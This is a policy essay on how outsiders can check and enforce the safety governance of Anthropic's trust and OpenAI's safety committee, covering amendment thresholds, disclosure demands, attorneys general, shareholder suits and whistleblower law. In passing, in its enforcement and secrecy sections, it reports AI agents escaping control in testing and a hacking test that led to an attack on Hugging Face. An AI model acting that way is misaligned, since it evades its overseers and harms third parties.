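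The former directors have asked a court for permission to challenge the new bylaws, and they may win. But even if they do, Magnum will have controlled the board in the meantime. A ban on dismissing members is therefore nearly useless if the company can rewrite the qualifications for membership.

### Who can change Anthropic's trust

Anthropic designed its trust with a way to override it. The first public figures on the override came from *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 online post whose author obtained the charter from the state of Delaware. Changing the trust's rights in the charter required one of two combinations of votes, both of which became harder to assemble in November 2025.

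| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A general supermajority | 75% of the voting power, leaving out the trust's own shares | 85%, counted the same way |
| Founders and investors together | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the Series A investors' shares and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |

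Either route also needed approval from 75% of the directors. On a board of seven that means six, so any two of the trust's four directors could have blocked the amendment. This was strong protection if the trust filled its seats. The post's author had suspected that the trust was powerless, but tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable" after learning more about who held the shares.

The charter of September 2026, the last before the listing preparations were complete, was even stricter about the trust's shares. In it, loops found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. However, loops inferred that the trust agreement, which was still secret, must contain a way to dismantle the trust. If so, the conversion rule protects the trust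 only from people who can't change that agreement, because anyone who can may be able to replace the trustees with people who will consent to the conversion.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November changed who has these votes. The old joint route relied on preferred shares, which investors normally exchange for common stock when a company lists. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together, they need no outside investor to agree, and the 85% figure no longer describes the easiest way to undo the trust. Anyone copying the design should use the current rule in the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with its prospectus, not the 2024 charter.

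The prospectus also provides for the possibility that the Class T stock will stop serving its purpose. According to the Reuters report published by KSL, Anthropic described these arrangements as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the stock, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but this is a weak fallback because those provisions require little of directors.

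### The arithmetic of 85%

It is still worth working out what an 85% rule would mean at a company whose founders have 50.1% of the votes, because other companies may copy both. Everyone else has 49.9%. Outside shareholders could therefore never remove the trust without the founders, even if every one of them wanted to. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, so the share of the remaining votes they would have to win is

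(85 − 50.1) ÷ 49.9 ≈ 70%

Under the earlier 75% rule they would have needed only half of them.

Anthropic's founders would need less support from other shareholders if their ordinary shares, about a tenth of the company, are counted too. Amazon and Google hold more than a quarter of the stock without votes, so the founders' ordinary shares might carry around 14% of the remaining 49.9% of votes. The founders would then need about 65% of everyone else's votes. Low turnout would increase the support they need, because the 2024 charter counted all the shares in existence, which gave not voting the same effect as voting no. If a fifth of the 49.9% went unused and the founders had only their special share, they would need 87% of the votes that others cast.

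The founders would probably seek the votes of 70% of outside shareholders just after the trust had held back a valuable model. Many investors would then be glad to see the trust removed, so the threshold may be easier to reach than it sounds. Employees are harder to predict, because some would want to protect the value of their shares while others joined the company for its mission. A vote of founders and employees would at least involve people who know what the model can do. But the founders run the company and the employees work for them, so these voters are nearly the same people the trust is supposed to check.

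This balance will change again when most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone. Under an 85% rule, holders of just over 15% of the votes could then block changes to the trust even if all other holders supported them.

### Companies that foundations own

Denmark has much more experience than the United States with companies whose controlling owner nobody can buy out or vote out. Foundations control some of its largest businesses, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. A founder who gives shares to such a foundation cannot take them back, and the board needs a public authority's permission to change the foundation's charter.

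About 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, against about 10% of other companies, according to the most often quoted figure from research by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of foundation ownership, because a founder is more likely to set up a foundation for a business that is already doing well. Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared listed Danish companies in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) and found that those with foundation owners performed no worse than the rest. This is evidence against the claim that a company must suffer if its investors can't remove the people in control.

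*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that foundation-owned companies performed better when there was more distance between the foundation's board and the company's managers, for example because different people sat on the foundation's board and the company's board. OpenAI does badly by this measure because its boards overlap heavily.

However, we can learn little from the Danish evidence about whether such an owner would stop a profitable product. Fried and Reiter point out that the Novo Nordisk Foundation funds medical research and other good works from the company's profits, so it mostly wants what other shareholders want. When it fell out with the company's board in October 2025, it wanted faster commercial change, and seven directors, including the chair, announced they would leave. The dispute shows how quickly an entrenched owner can replace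 a board. But an AI trust would use the same power to reduce profits, so the people losing money would have much more reason to look for a way around it.

### The case for keeping a way out

Making a body unamendable also makes its flaws permanent. Its purpose may become outdated, or its members may be lazy or eccentric and choose successors like themselves. Fried and Reiter call such members "agents without principals", because nobody can replace them or measure how well they serve humanity. Most critics worry that they will do too little, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much and harm both investors and their own cause. Their two examples are the Ben & Jerry's board, which ended up with a licensee who could sell in the occupied territories indefinitely, and OpenAI's board in 2023.

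Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Anthropic's "kill switch" restrains trustees because "they don't want to be thrown out". He expected them to push the company in their direction but back off if investors strongly objected. He also argued that a structure has to work for decades, when the people in charge may be nothing like the current ones. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper, so he is not a complete outsider.)

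Anthropic's own lawyers gave similar reasons. Morley and colleagues called the supermajority rule "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees' actions. They described the trust as a "modest experiment", and it makes sense to be able to stop an experiment. They said the required majority rises because the company would learn from experience and the need for commitment would grow as its technology became more powerful. This principle is sensible, and it counts against any later change that makes the trust easier to override.

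Fried and Reiter are right that directors whom nobody can remove may misjudge how strong they are. But their two failures are odd evidence for making such directors easier to remove, because both boards were unremovable only on paper. OpenAI's board gave in after five days, and the owners of Ben & Jerry's got around its board within a year and emptied it within five. A kill switch might have made the directors more careful or made them give up sooner. Fried and Reiter accept that it increases the risk of trustees doing too little, and they don't claim to know whether society is better off with it.

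They also expect investors would not use the switch if humanity were really in danger. This seems optimistic. In any real dispute, the trustees will say a model is dangerous, management will say it is safe, and investors with a lot of money at stake will find it easy to believe management.

It should be possible to change or abolish a good body, but only through a slow, public process that management and the shareholders who lose money from caution cannot use on their own. Several countries protect their constitutions this way. Sweden, for instance, changes its fundamental laws only after parliament has voted for the same text twice, with a general election in between.

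### Protections to demand

The first clause gives the body a say in its own future and covers the indirect methods as well as the obvious one:

> No change to the body's powers, budget, access to information or rules of membership takes effect without its written consent. This includes changes made by merger, by issuing or converting shares, or by moving models, computing power or safety staff to an entity the body does not oversee. It also includes changes to this clause.

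Without the last sentence, a company could delete the protection first and the body afterwards. The words "rules of membership" would have prevented Magnum from imposing its term limit without the board's agreement. Management could still reorganize the company without the body's consent if it gave the body authority over the new entity too, which answers any objection that the clause would block a reorganization. The clause should be in every document that can alter the body, which for a trust means the trust agreement as well as the charter.

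> The company will publish the full text of any proposed change, with its reasons, at least [90] days before anyone votes on it. The body may publish a reply. The company will announce the result, and how each class of shares voted, within two days.

A long notice period gives trustees time to hire lawyers, tell the public and fill any empty seats. Fried and Reiter found that Anthropic's charter gave the trust only five days' notice of certain major transactions, which is barely enough time to arrange a meeting. Notifying the public is just as important as notifying the trustees. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz described the trust as operating under undisclosed rules, so until then outsiders could not have known whether anyone had changed them. OpenAI must already notify the attorneys general of some changes, but they have no duty to tell anyone else.

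The third clause supplies the way out:

> If the body refuses consent, the company may make the change only if [outside body] agrees that it is consistent with the company's mission and shareholders approve it by [two-thirds] in two votes at least 12 months apart. Shares with special voting rights count as one vote each.

The outside consent-holder prevents people who want the body gone from removing it on their own. In Denmark a public authority does this job. An American company could name a court-appointed trustee, a university or a separate charity, as long as the company neither funds it nor chooses its leaders. No choice is completely safe, because an outsider who can agree to a change will come under pressure to do so. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made a listing difficult, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement.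 This pressure is one reason to require the shareholders' votes as well.

The year between votes gives a particular quarrel time to pass. If investors are angry because the body delayed one model, most will probably have lost interest by the second vote, but a body that is really failing will still be failing. The drawback is that a bad body stays in place for at least a year. Its members can remove a colleague for misconduct in the meantime, but nobody can quickly remove all of them, which a company that depends on fast decisions will call intolerable.

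Founders will resist the last sentence of the clause most, since it cancels their special votes on this one question. Campaigners who can't win it should ask for the founders' votes to be left out of the count, or at least for a separate majority of the other shareholders. If the company refuses every form of consent, campaigners should still insist on 90 days' public notice. This is almost no burden on the company, and if it wants to dismantle its safety body, it will have to explain why during those three months.

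## Getting disclosure that lets outsiders check a body's authority

Ninety days' notice of a rule change helps outsiders only if they can read the current rules. Outsiders couldn't read the rules of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) for its first three years, and they still can't read the resolution that sets out what OpenAI's safety committee may do. Campaigners therefore have to demand disclosure as well as notice, and they need to know which documents to ask for.

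### What a press release leaves out

When Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, it described the trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. Readers can learn the trust's purpose from this description, but to judge its authority they also need to know who has to obey the trustees, what exceptions apply and who can overrule them. Companies seldom include these details in announcements.

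Even an accurate description of a body's powers can be useless for checking its authority. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. That description would fit a 60% threshold that a few investors could easily reach or a 95% threshold that nobody could. A press release also isn't binding, and the charter prevails if they conflict.

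### Which document to ask for

| Document | What it can show | Who can read it before a listing | Who can read it after a US listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Who elects the directors and what votes it takes to change that | Anyone, for a fee, if the company is a Delaware one | Anyone |
| Bylaws | How the board meets, fills seats and creates committees | Directors, and shareholders with a proper reason | Anyone |
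| Trust agreement | Who chooses the trustees, what they may do and who can end the trust | Whoever the company shows it to | Anyone, if the company files it |
| Voting agreement | Whether a shareholder, including a trust, has promised to vote a certain way | The people who signed it | Anyone, if it is important and still in force |
| Committee mandate | What the committee may decide, and whether silence counts as approval | Directors | Anyone, for the committees on audit, pay and nominations; a safety committee's only if the company chooses |
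| Minutes | What members discussed and decided | Directors, and sometimes shareholders who go to court | The same people |
| Record of interventions | How often the body used its powers, and what happened | Whoever keeps it | The same people |

The certificate is the obvious place to start, because the company can't prevent anyone from ordering it. It is worth ordering a new copy before relying on it, since Anthropic amended its certificate in September 2026 and loops expected another amendment just before the listing. It is also worth noting any terms the certificate leaves to another agreement, because each one points to another document to ask for.

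A listed company must report changes to its charter or bylaws, and the arrival or departure of a director, within four business days. It must also disclose any arrangement that led it to choose a new director. Under that rule, nobody would have had to infer by elimination that the trust chose Chris Liddell. But the rule covers directors and senior executives, not trustees, and it is less clear that a company must promptly report every change to a trust agreement.

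### Investigating Anthropic's trust from outside

The 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* relied on three public sources: the company's announcement, the article by its lawyers and a Vox story. Vox had reported that the trust would elect a director in the fall of 2023. By spring 2024, Anthropic had not said whether the trust had done so or who was on the board.

The author took Anthropic's silence as a sign that the trust agreement's terms were weak and would embarrass the company, arguing that publishing it would otherwise do Anthropic very little harm. The suspicion was fair, but the inference was shaky because companies habitually keep most private agreements secret. Anthropic later listed its four directors and three remaining trustees and explained why two others had left, but it did not publish the agreement.

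The next step was to order the certificate of incorporation from Delaware, which settled several questions. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported the votes needed to change the trust's rights, and its author took the absence of anything bad as "a small positive update". The certificate also let the author make a vague worry specific. Anthropic had to warn the trust before a transfer of shares carrying at least half of the votes, and the author would have preferred a threshold of 2%.

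On other points the certificate gave a rule without the facts needed to apply it. The trust would get its full set of seats on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. By November 2024 the company had reportedly raised $13.7 billion, so one reader thought the trust probably had its majority already. But the eight months ran from the board's determination, and outsiders could not know whether the board had made one.

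The most useful clue was that the votes listed in the certificate didn't fit well with Anthropic's description of a supermajority of stockholders that could overrule the trustees. The author suspected that the company was describing a second way to change the trust, set out in the trust agreement, and concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from that agreement. This was a good guess, since the lawyers' article had mentioned ways to amend the agreement that aren't in the certificate.

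Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the certificates and put them in a public folder. The software developer Willison (2026) found the folder when he asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to look for the company's mission statements. The earliest version, from 2021, committed Anthropic to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 had "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. This change looks harmless, but readers of OpenAI's tax filings also compared old versions and noticed that the word "safely" had gone.

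As late as 7 October 2026, loops counted three agreements that the public could not read: the trust agreement, a voting agreement and an investors' rights agreement. The voting agreement was the most worrying. Anthropic's certificate permitted the trust's "entry into the Voting Agreement", which implied that the trust had signed it or was going to. If so, the trustees might have promised to appoint certain directors, and their right to choose a majority of the board would have given them much less control than it seemed to.

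### What the listing revealed

Anthropic (2026) sent a confidential draft prospectus to the US securities regulator on 1 June, as the rules allow. Bilanz reported that by late October the company's executives had met stock-market investors to gauge their interest. The public version came out on 26 October with 33 exhibits, and the shares were trading within weeks, so outsiders had very little time to object to the trust's terms before the sale.

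The exhibits most relevant to governance, going by the list in Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, are:

- **3.1 to 3.5:** the charter and bylaws, in five documents
- **4.1 to 4.7:** an investors' rights agreement, among financing contracts with suppliers
- **10.1 to 10.14:** a stockholders' agreement and two charities' proxies, among other contracts
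- **99.1 and 99.2:** the trust and founder agreements

The trust agreement is therefore now public. The voting agreement apparently is not, since no exhibit on the list has that name. It most likely no longer exists, because private companies' voting agreements usually end when the company goes public, and the stockholders' agreement may have replaced part of it. But the trust chose four directors before the listing, and outsiders still can't rule out that a private promise influenced those choices.

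The titles of some exhibits don't show why they matter. The proxies are irrevocable and let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities, so those charities don't act as independent shareholders. Employees who join a rival lose their special voting stock, which is understandable but excludes people who may know a lot about the company's safety problems from any employee vote on a director.

Anthropic also blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts. US rules let a company withhold terms that it keeps confidential and considers immaterial. The missing terms include the revenue targets that Google can attach to $30 billion of funding. A delay to a major model could conceivably make Anthropic miss a target, so these numbers affect how much a delay would cost. The exhibits therefore show the trustees' legal power much better than their practical power.

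A reader short of time should start with three parts of the prospectus: the risk factors about governance, the chapter on the governance structure and its goals, and the description of the capital stock. Companies have a strong incentive to be frank in the risk factors, because investors can sue over omitted risks. On the cover, Anthropic uses the word "generally" when describing the trust's authority over directors, and the detailed terms contain the exceptions.

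The trust was not powerless, but the 2024 post was right about where to look. Outsiders had been asking for more than two years who could overrule the trustees, and Mowshowitz reached a conclusion within two days of the prospectus coming out. Outsiders still have no record of what the trustees have asked for, opposed or prevented.

### What OpenAI has and hasn't published

OpenAI's situation is nearly the reverse. The attorneys general published the terms of its restructuring, and its chair's testimony gives some idea of how often its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has acted. But the document that defines the committee's authority is still secret. It is a "unanimous written consent", a resolution that directors pass by all signing it instead of meeting.

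The consent might show whether the SSC can stop a training run and whether a release can go ahead if the committee doesn't reply. The contract that gives the committee its approval right should show what counts as a safety decision. Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI could easily clarify this by disclosing the relevant wording. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, and campaigners could request it from him under the state's public-records law. He might well refuse, because the law has exemptions for investigations and he is now suing OpenAI.

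The coalition also listed eight topics for OpenAI's first annual report, which had not appeared by early December. OpenAI could cover three of them mostly by releasing text it already has: what "safety and security" includes, whether the nonprofit keeps its powers after a listing, and what standard a director must meet to be called independent. The disclosure on independence should also name the members of the business's committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations.

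Not For Private Gain also asks when the SSC used its authority in the past year, how it learned of incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and what staff, money and access to technology it had. It asks for specific numbers on resources so that readers can compare one year with the next. This is sensible, because a vague phrase such as "dedicated support" could truthfully describe two part-time assistants.

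The remaining two questions are how directors handle their duties to both boards and how OpenAI would carry out its promise to stop competing with a rival and start helping it. These are the easiest to answer with pleasant generalities. The coalition partly guarded against this by asking for actual cases in which the two duties conflicted and for the directors' decisions in those cases.

### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

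Companies have three legitimate reasons to keep some records private. The first is security, because a safety committee's papers may describe how a model escaped from a test environment or how it could help someone make a weapon. The second is commercial, because competitors would like to know launch dates and chip prices. The third is that people speak less freely when they expect the public to read what they said.

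Some evidence supports the worry about candor. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity among newer members in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), but they found that those members came better prepared too, and thought this effect was larger. If publication after five years can make central bankers more cautious, publication after five weeks would probably do more damage to a safety committee whose members have to question the chief executive's plans.

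None of these reasons justifies hiding what a body is allowed to do. A trust agreement contains no dangerous science or chip prices, and the debate over its terms ended before it was signed. Anthropic was still able to sell shares after publishing its agreement.

Secrecy mostly keeps the trust's terms from employees and the public, who might defend the trust. A better objection to publishing the text is that it shows a hostile investor how to remove the trust, but an investor large enough to try has lawyers who can ask to see the terms before investing.

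There is also a precedent at Meta, which set up a trust to support its Oversight Board. The board decides whether certain posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram. The Oversight Board (2026) publishes the trust agreement, which sets out the trustees' powers section by section. The Oversight Board (2023) also published an earlier amendment with a complete copy of the amended agreement. Readers could see which section had been removed and that Meta committed itself only to "intend to follow" the board's decisions on content, which is weaker than a promise to follow them. The much higher stakes at an AI company make it stranger for one to publish less than this.

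### What partial disclosure can offer

A company that refuses full disclosure may agree to publish a redacted text. This works well for a contract that mixes a committee's powers with commercial terms, provided that the company keeps the headings and gives a reason for each redaction. The company could still black out an exception that limits the committee's powers, so someone who has read the whole document should confirm that it hasn't.

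Counts of interventions reveal almost nothing sensitive, but they should include more than formal refusals and requests. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on requests for secret surveillance, had rejected only about a dozen of some 34,000 applications by the end of 2012, and critics called it a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that over three months the court's involvement had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of cases. The SSC has delayed models more often by asking questions than by formal request, so leaving the questions out of the count would make it look inactive.

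Even an accurate count of zero refusals may mean that managers bring only safe models to the committee, or that the committee approves everything. The number of models it reviewed and the length of each delay would help readers tell which.

The third option is an outside lawyer's opinion. The author of the 2024 posts suggested letting a trusted outsider read the trust agreement under a confidentiality agreement and report any big concerns. The outsider should answer fixed questions, because lawyers who choose their own tend to produce pages of assumptions. For example:

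> Can anyone remove a member or change the body's powers without the body's consent? Does a release go ahead if the body does not reply? Has the body or any member agreed with anyone on how to vote?

Campaigners should have a say in choosing the lawyer, and the company should publish the full legal opinion. OpenAI released only a summary of WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal, so outsiders had to trust both the law firm and whoever wrote the summary.

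### Disclosure demands, in order of priority

| | Demand | What it would prove | What it would leave unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The current text of every document that creates, limits or can override the body | Its legal powers and who can take them away | Whether its members use them, and whether staff or suppliers could defeat them |
| 2 | Every amendment and change of membership, within four business days | That nobody has quietly weakened the body | Why a change happened |
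| 3 | A yearly count of reviews, refusals and delays, including delays caused by questions | That the body acts, and roughly what this costs the company | Whether it acted in the right cases |
| 4 | Its staff and budget, and how long it had each safety assessment before the release | Whether it had the means to do its job | Whether the assessments were honest |
| 5 | A short account of each refusal or delay, within a year | What the company changed as a result | What the body missed |
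| 6 | An outside lawyer's answers, if the company refuses the first demand | The main legal powers, if the lawyer is careful | Anything the lawyer wasn't asked |
| 7 | Minutes, after five years | How the members reasoned | Anything in time to act on it |

The text defining the body's powers comes first because it takes little effort to publish and nobody can interpret the other disclosures without it. If a committee delayed two models, for instance, outsiders need to know whether it could have stopped them or could only ask the company to. Minutes come last because they are the most sensitive and arrive too late.

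The order of demands depends on the company. At OpenAI the first demand is mainly for one resolution and one contract. At Anthropic campaigners have largely won that demand, so they should move on to amendments and counts. The trustees' commentary in Anthropic's annual *Public Benefit Report* would be a natural place for a count. When they ask, campaigners could quote Daniela Amodei's foreword to the same report, in which she wrote of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

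If a company refuses to publish the text, that does not prove the text is weak. Anthropic kept its thresholds quiet in 2024, and its best-known critic tentatively decided that they were reasonable after reading them. But someone judging a concession should give a company no credit for powers that outsiders can't read. A draft of the first two demands might read:

> The company will keep on its website the current text of every document that gives the body a power, limits that power or lets anyone override it, including agreements with shareholders. It will publish any change to these documents or to the body's membership within four business days, with the old wording marked. If it withholds a passage, it will give the reason, and the body will confirm in writing that the passage does not affect its powers.

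The words "including agreements with shareholders" cover a voting agreement like the one loops was looking for. The last sentence makes the body responsible for the redactions, so its members can't later complain about an exception they helped to hide. Companies may reply that an agreement also belongs to the investors who signed it and can't be published without their consent. That may be true of existing agreements, but a company can put permission to publish into every new one, and investors who want its shares are unlikely to refuse to invest because of it.

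## Getting the rules enforced: attorneys general, shareholders, courts and staff

If a company releases a model without the committee consent its published rules require, someone needs a legal right to object and a remedy that takes effect before any harm occurs. State officials supervise charities, shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), and a purpose trust depends mainly on the enforcers named in its agreement.

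### Attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it. If a charity's directors neglect its purpose, an attorney general can ask a court to order them to follow it, repay losses or step down. New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights nonprofit, in 2020 over its leaders' spending. The association's longtime chief resigned just before the trial in January 2024, and the jury found that he owed it more than $4 million.

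In September 2025 the two attorneys general told OpenAI's board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). Under this theory, a reckless release could violate charity law even if it broke no other law. No court has ruled on the theory in OpenAI's case.

OpenAI's restructuring agreements gave the attorneys general more specific rights. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the business four times a year. OpenAI must give him 21 days' notice of a major governance change, and that period starts only when he has all the material facts. He can hire experts to examine the change at the nonprofit's expense. Disputes go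 to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

None of this gives him advance notice of a model, so OpenAI could announce, release and withdraw a dangerous one between two quarterly meetings. The notice period gives him time to go to court over a governance change, but it doesn't let him forbid one. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, so he would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to keep its promise. His agreement not to object was also conditional on OpenAI having told him the truth. If it had not, he could in theory reopen the restructuring, but a judge would be very reluctant to undo a deal on which investors have since staked $122 billion.

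Most state action against OpenAI since October 2025 has been unrelated to governance. Florida sued the company and Altman personally in June 2026, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including negligence and product liability. By November, at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT users, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

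More attorneys general got involved after the attack on Hugging Face. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to Altman, asking OpenAI to preserve its records and stop the kind of hacking test that had gone wrong, and demanding that it protect whistleblowers. They relied on consumer-protection and privacy laws, but the letter was not binding. The Alabama Attorney General then issued a subpoena, announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of that month.

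California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants a judge to order changes in its practices, impose penalties and take away any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The front page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. These also apply to companies with no affiliated charity, which is encouraging for campaigners elsewhere. But the case may be decided on whether OpenAI misled or endangered the public, without the court considering whether its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) did its job. Bonta could still raise the restructuring agreements, since California's courts read the unfair-competition law broadly. No enforcement action by Delaware's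 attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has come to light.

According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to his office during the investigation that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times in testing. But he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If a state official with subpoena power struggles to get documents, a right to regular meetings is probably not worth much by itself. Campaigners who can influence the next such agreement should ask for a right to named documents, such as every safety assessment that goes to the committee.

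### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

Delaware restricts who may sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance profit, the people affected and the public benefit. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares when they sue. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At the $83 offer price, $2 million buys

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,097 Anthropic shares

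A hundred people with 241 shares each could therefore qualify. Anthropic's seven founders held about 240 million shares each, which together made up about a tenth of the company, so it had roughly 17 billion shares in total. Without the special rule for listed companies, plaintiffs would need 2% of those, or about 340 million shares worth some $28 billion. OpenAI is still private, and at its March valuation of $852 billion, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion. Microsoft could easily meet that test, but investors with so much at stake seldom sue a company for being too eager to sell its product.

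Shareholder suits against directors are usually derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf. The plaintiffs must normally have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so campaigners would have to buy shares before the dispute. They must also ask the board to sue first or show that asking would be pointless, for example because most directors have a personal interest in the outcome.

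Shareholders who sue must also show that the directors balanced the interests badly, and the law protects almost any informed, disinterested decision. Courts defer to directors partly because judges know less about the business and see the decision only after it has gone wrong. Decisions at a public benefit corporation (PBC) are even harder to judge because profit and public benefit have no common unit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". A judge can't easily say how much money the company should give up through delays to serve that purpose. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Precedents are also scarce, because few PBCs are listed and all of them are much smaller than Anthropic.

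Even a winning plaintiff may get little. Unless a PBC's charter says otherwise, a director who has no conflict of interest but balances competing interests badly has not acted in bad faith for the purposes of personal liability. If the charter also includes the usual liability waiver, that director pays no damages, and the plaintiff would most likely get a court order instead.

Shareholders have a better chance if they sue directors for failing to monitor risks. Directors of any Delaware company must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about its most serious risks, and the 2% rule does not apply to claims that they failed to do so. Boeing's directors settled such a claim over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million in 2021. Insurers paid the settlement, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience. A similar claim against an AI company's directors would need evidence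 that the board had no working way to learn about escaped models. A shareholder with even one share can ask to inspect board minutes for this evidence if they have a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing.

If OpenAI's shareholders ever wanted to sue its directors, they would have one advantage over Anthropic's. OpenAI's charter forbids directors to consider stockholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. A plaintiff could argue that directors who did so broke an outright prohibition, which is simpler to judge than a claim that they balanced competing interests badly. No court has ruled on such a claim, and the plaintiff would need proof of what the directors considered.

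### Who can enforce a trust

An attorney general can enforce a charitable trust, but has no obvious role in a purpose trust that holds shares in a business. Under Delaware law, the trust agreement can name an enforcer, and a court can appoint one if the agreement does not.

Enforcement may require somebody to sue trustees who neglect their work, or the trustees to sue a company that ignores them. The agreement for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) gives its trustees the right to sue the company. Critics of the trust doubted in 2024 that the trustees had this right, without which they would have had to rely on the company to sue itself.

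The trust also owns stock, which gives it a remedy that doesn't depend on the agreement. If Anthropic's board refused to seat a director whom the trustees had elected, the trust could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to decide who the directors are. The court handles such cases quickly and often orders the company to do nothing outside its ordinary business in the meantime. Anthropic would surely argue that releasing models is part of its ordinary business, so a company's charter should exclude the release of a disputed model from that category.

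Neglect by the trustees is harder to remedy. The company can sue them, but management has little reason to complain about trustees who leave it alone. Outside stockholders can sue only if they have held 10% of the relevant votes for a year. A demand could include another enforcer, such as a charity that the company neither funds nor controls.

OpenAI has a different enforcement gap. The OpenAI Foundation owns special shares and could use the same fast procedure in a dispute over directors. But the SSC's approval right comes from a contract between the Foundation and the business. If the business released a model without approval, it would normally be up to the Foundation to sue. Unless the unpublished contract lets the SSC sue in its own name, it would need votes from the Foundation's directors, all of whom except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the board of the business.

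### Musk v. OpenAI

Private people can rarely enforce a charity's promises. In California, they can ask the attorney general for relator status, which is permission to sue in his place. Elon Musk applied and Attorney General Rob Bonta refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a notice the company filed in Musk's lawsuit.

That lawsuit could continue because Musk was also a donor. He co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years, and he argued that his gifts created a charitable trust with a binding purpose. At trial, he mainly claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached this trust and unjustly enriched themselves, with Microsoft's help. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in gains returned and Altman removed. When the attorneys general accepted the restructuring, his lawyer said they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct",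 as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

After a trial of about three weeks in spring 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict, and Musk said he would appeal.

The case therefore left open whether OpenAI had kept its word and whether a donor can ever hold a charity to its founding purpose. Someone who thinks a company is abandoning its mission has only a few years to sue, and may lose the claim by waiting to see how bad things get. California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, which is another reason for campaigners to take their evidence to him.

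Musk did obtain testimony under oath, including the only public account of how often the SSC has delayed a model. But he had enormous resources and could sue as a donor, which almost nobody else can do. A coalition of nonprofits could not count on reaching trial.

### Staff and California's SB 53

Employees often know about a breach before attorneys general, shareholders or courts do. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a law firm's briefing, calls California's SB 53 the first US law regulating developers of the most advanced models. The law requires those developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic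 risk. Employees who are punished for reporting can sue and recover their legal fees. Once they show that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

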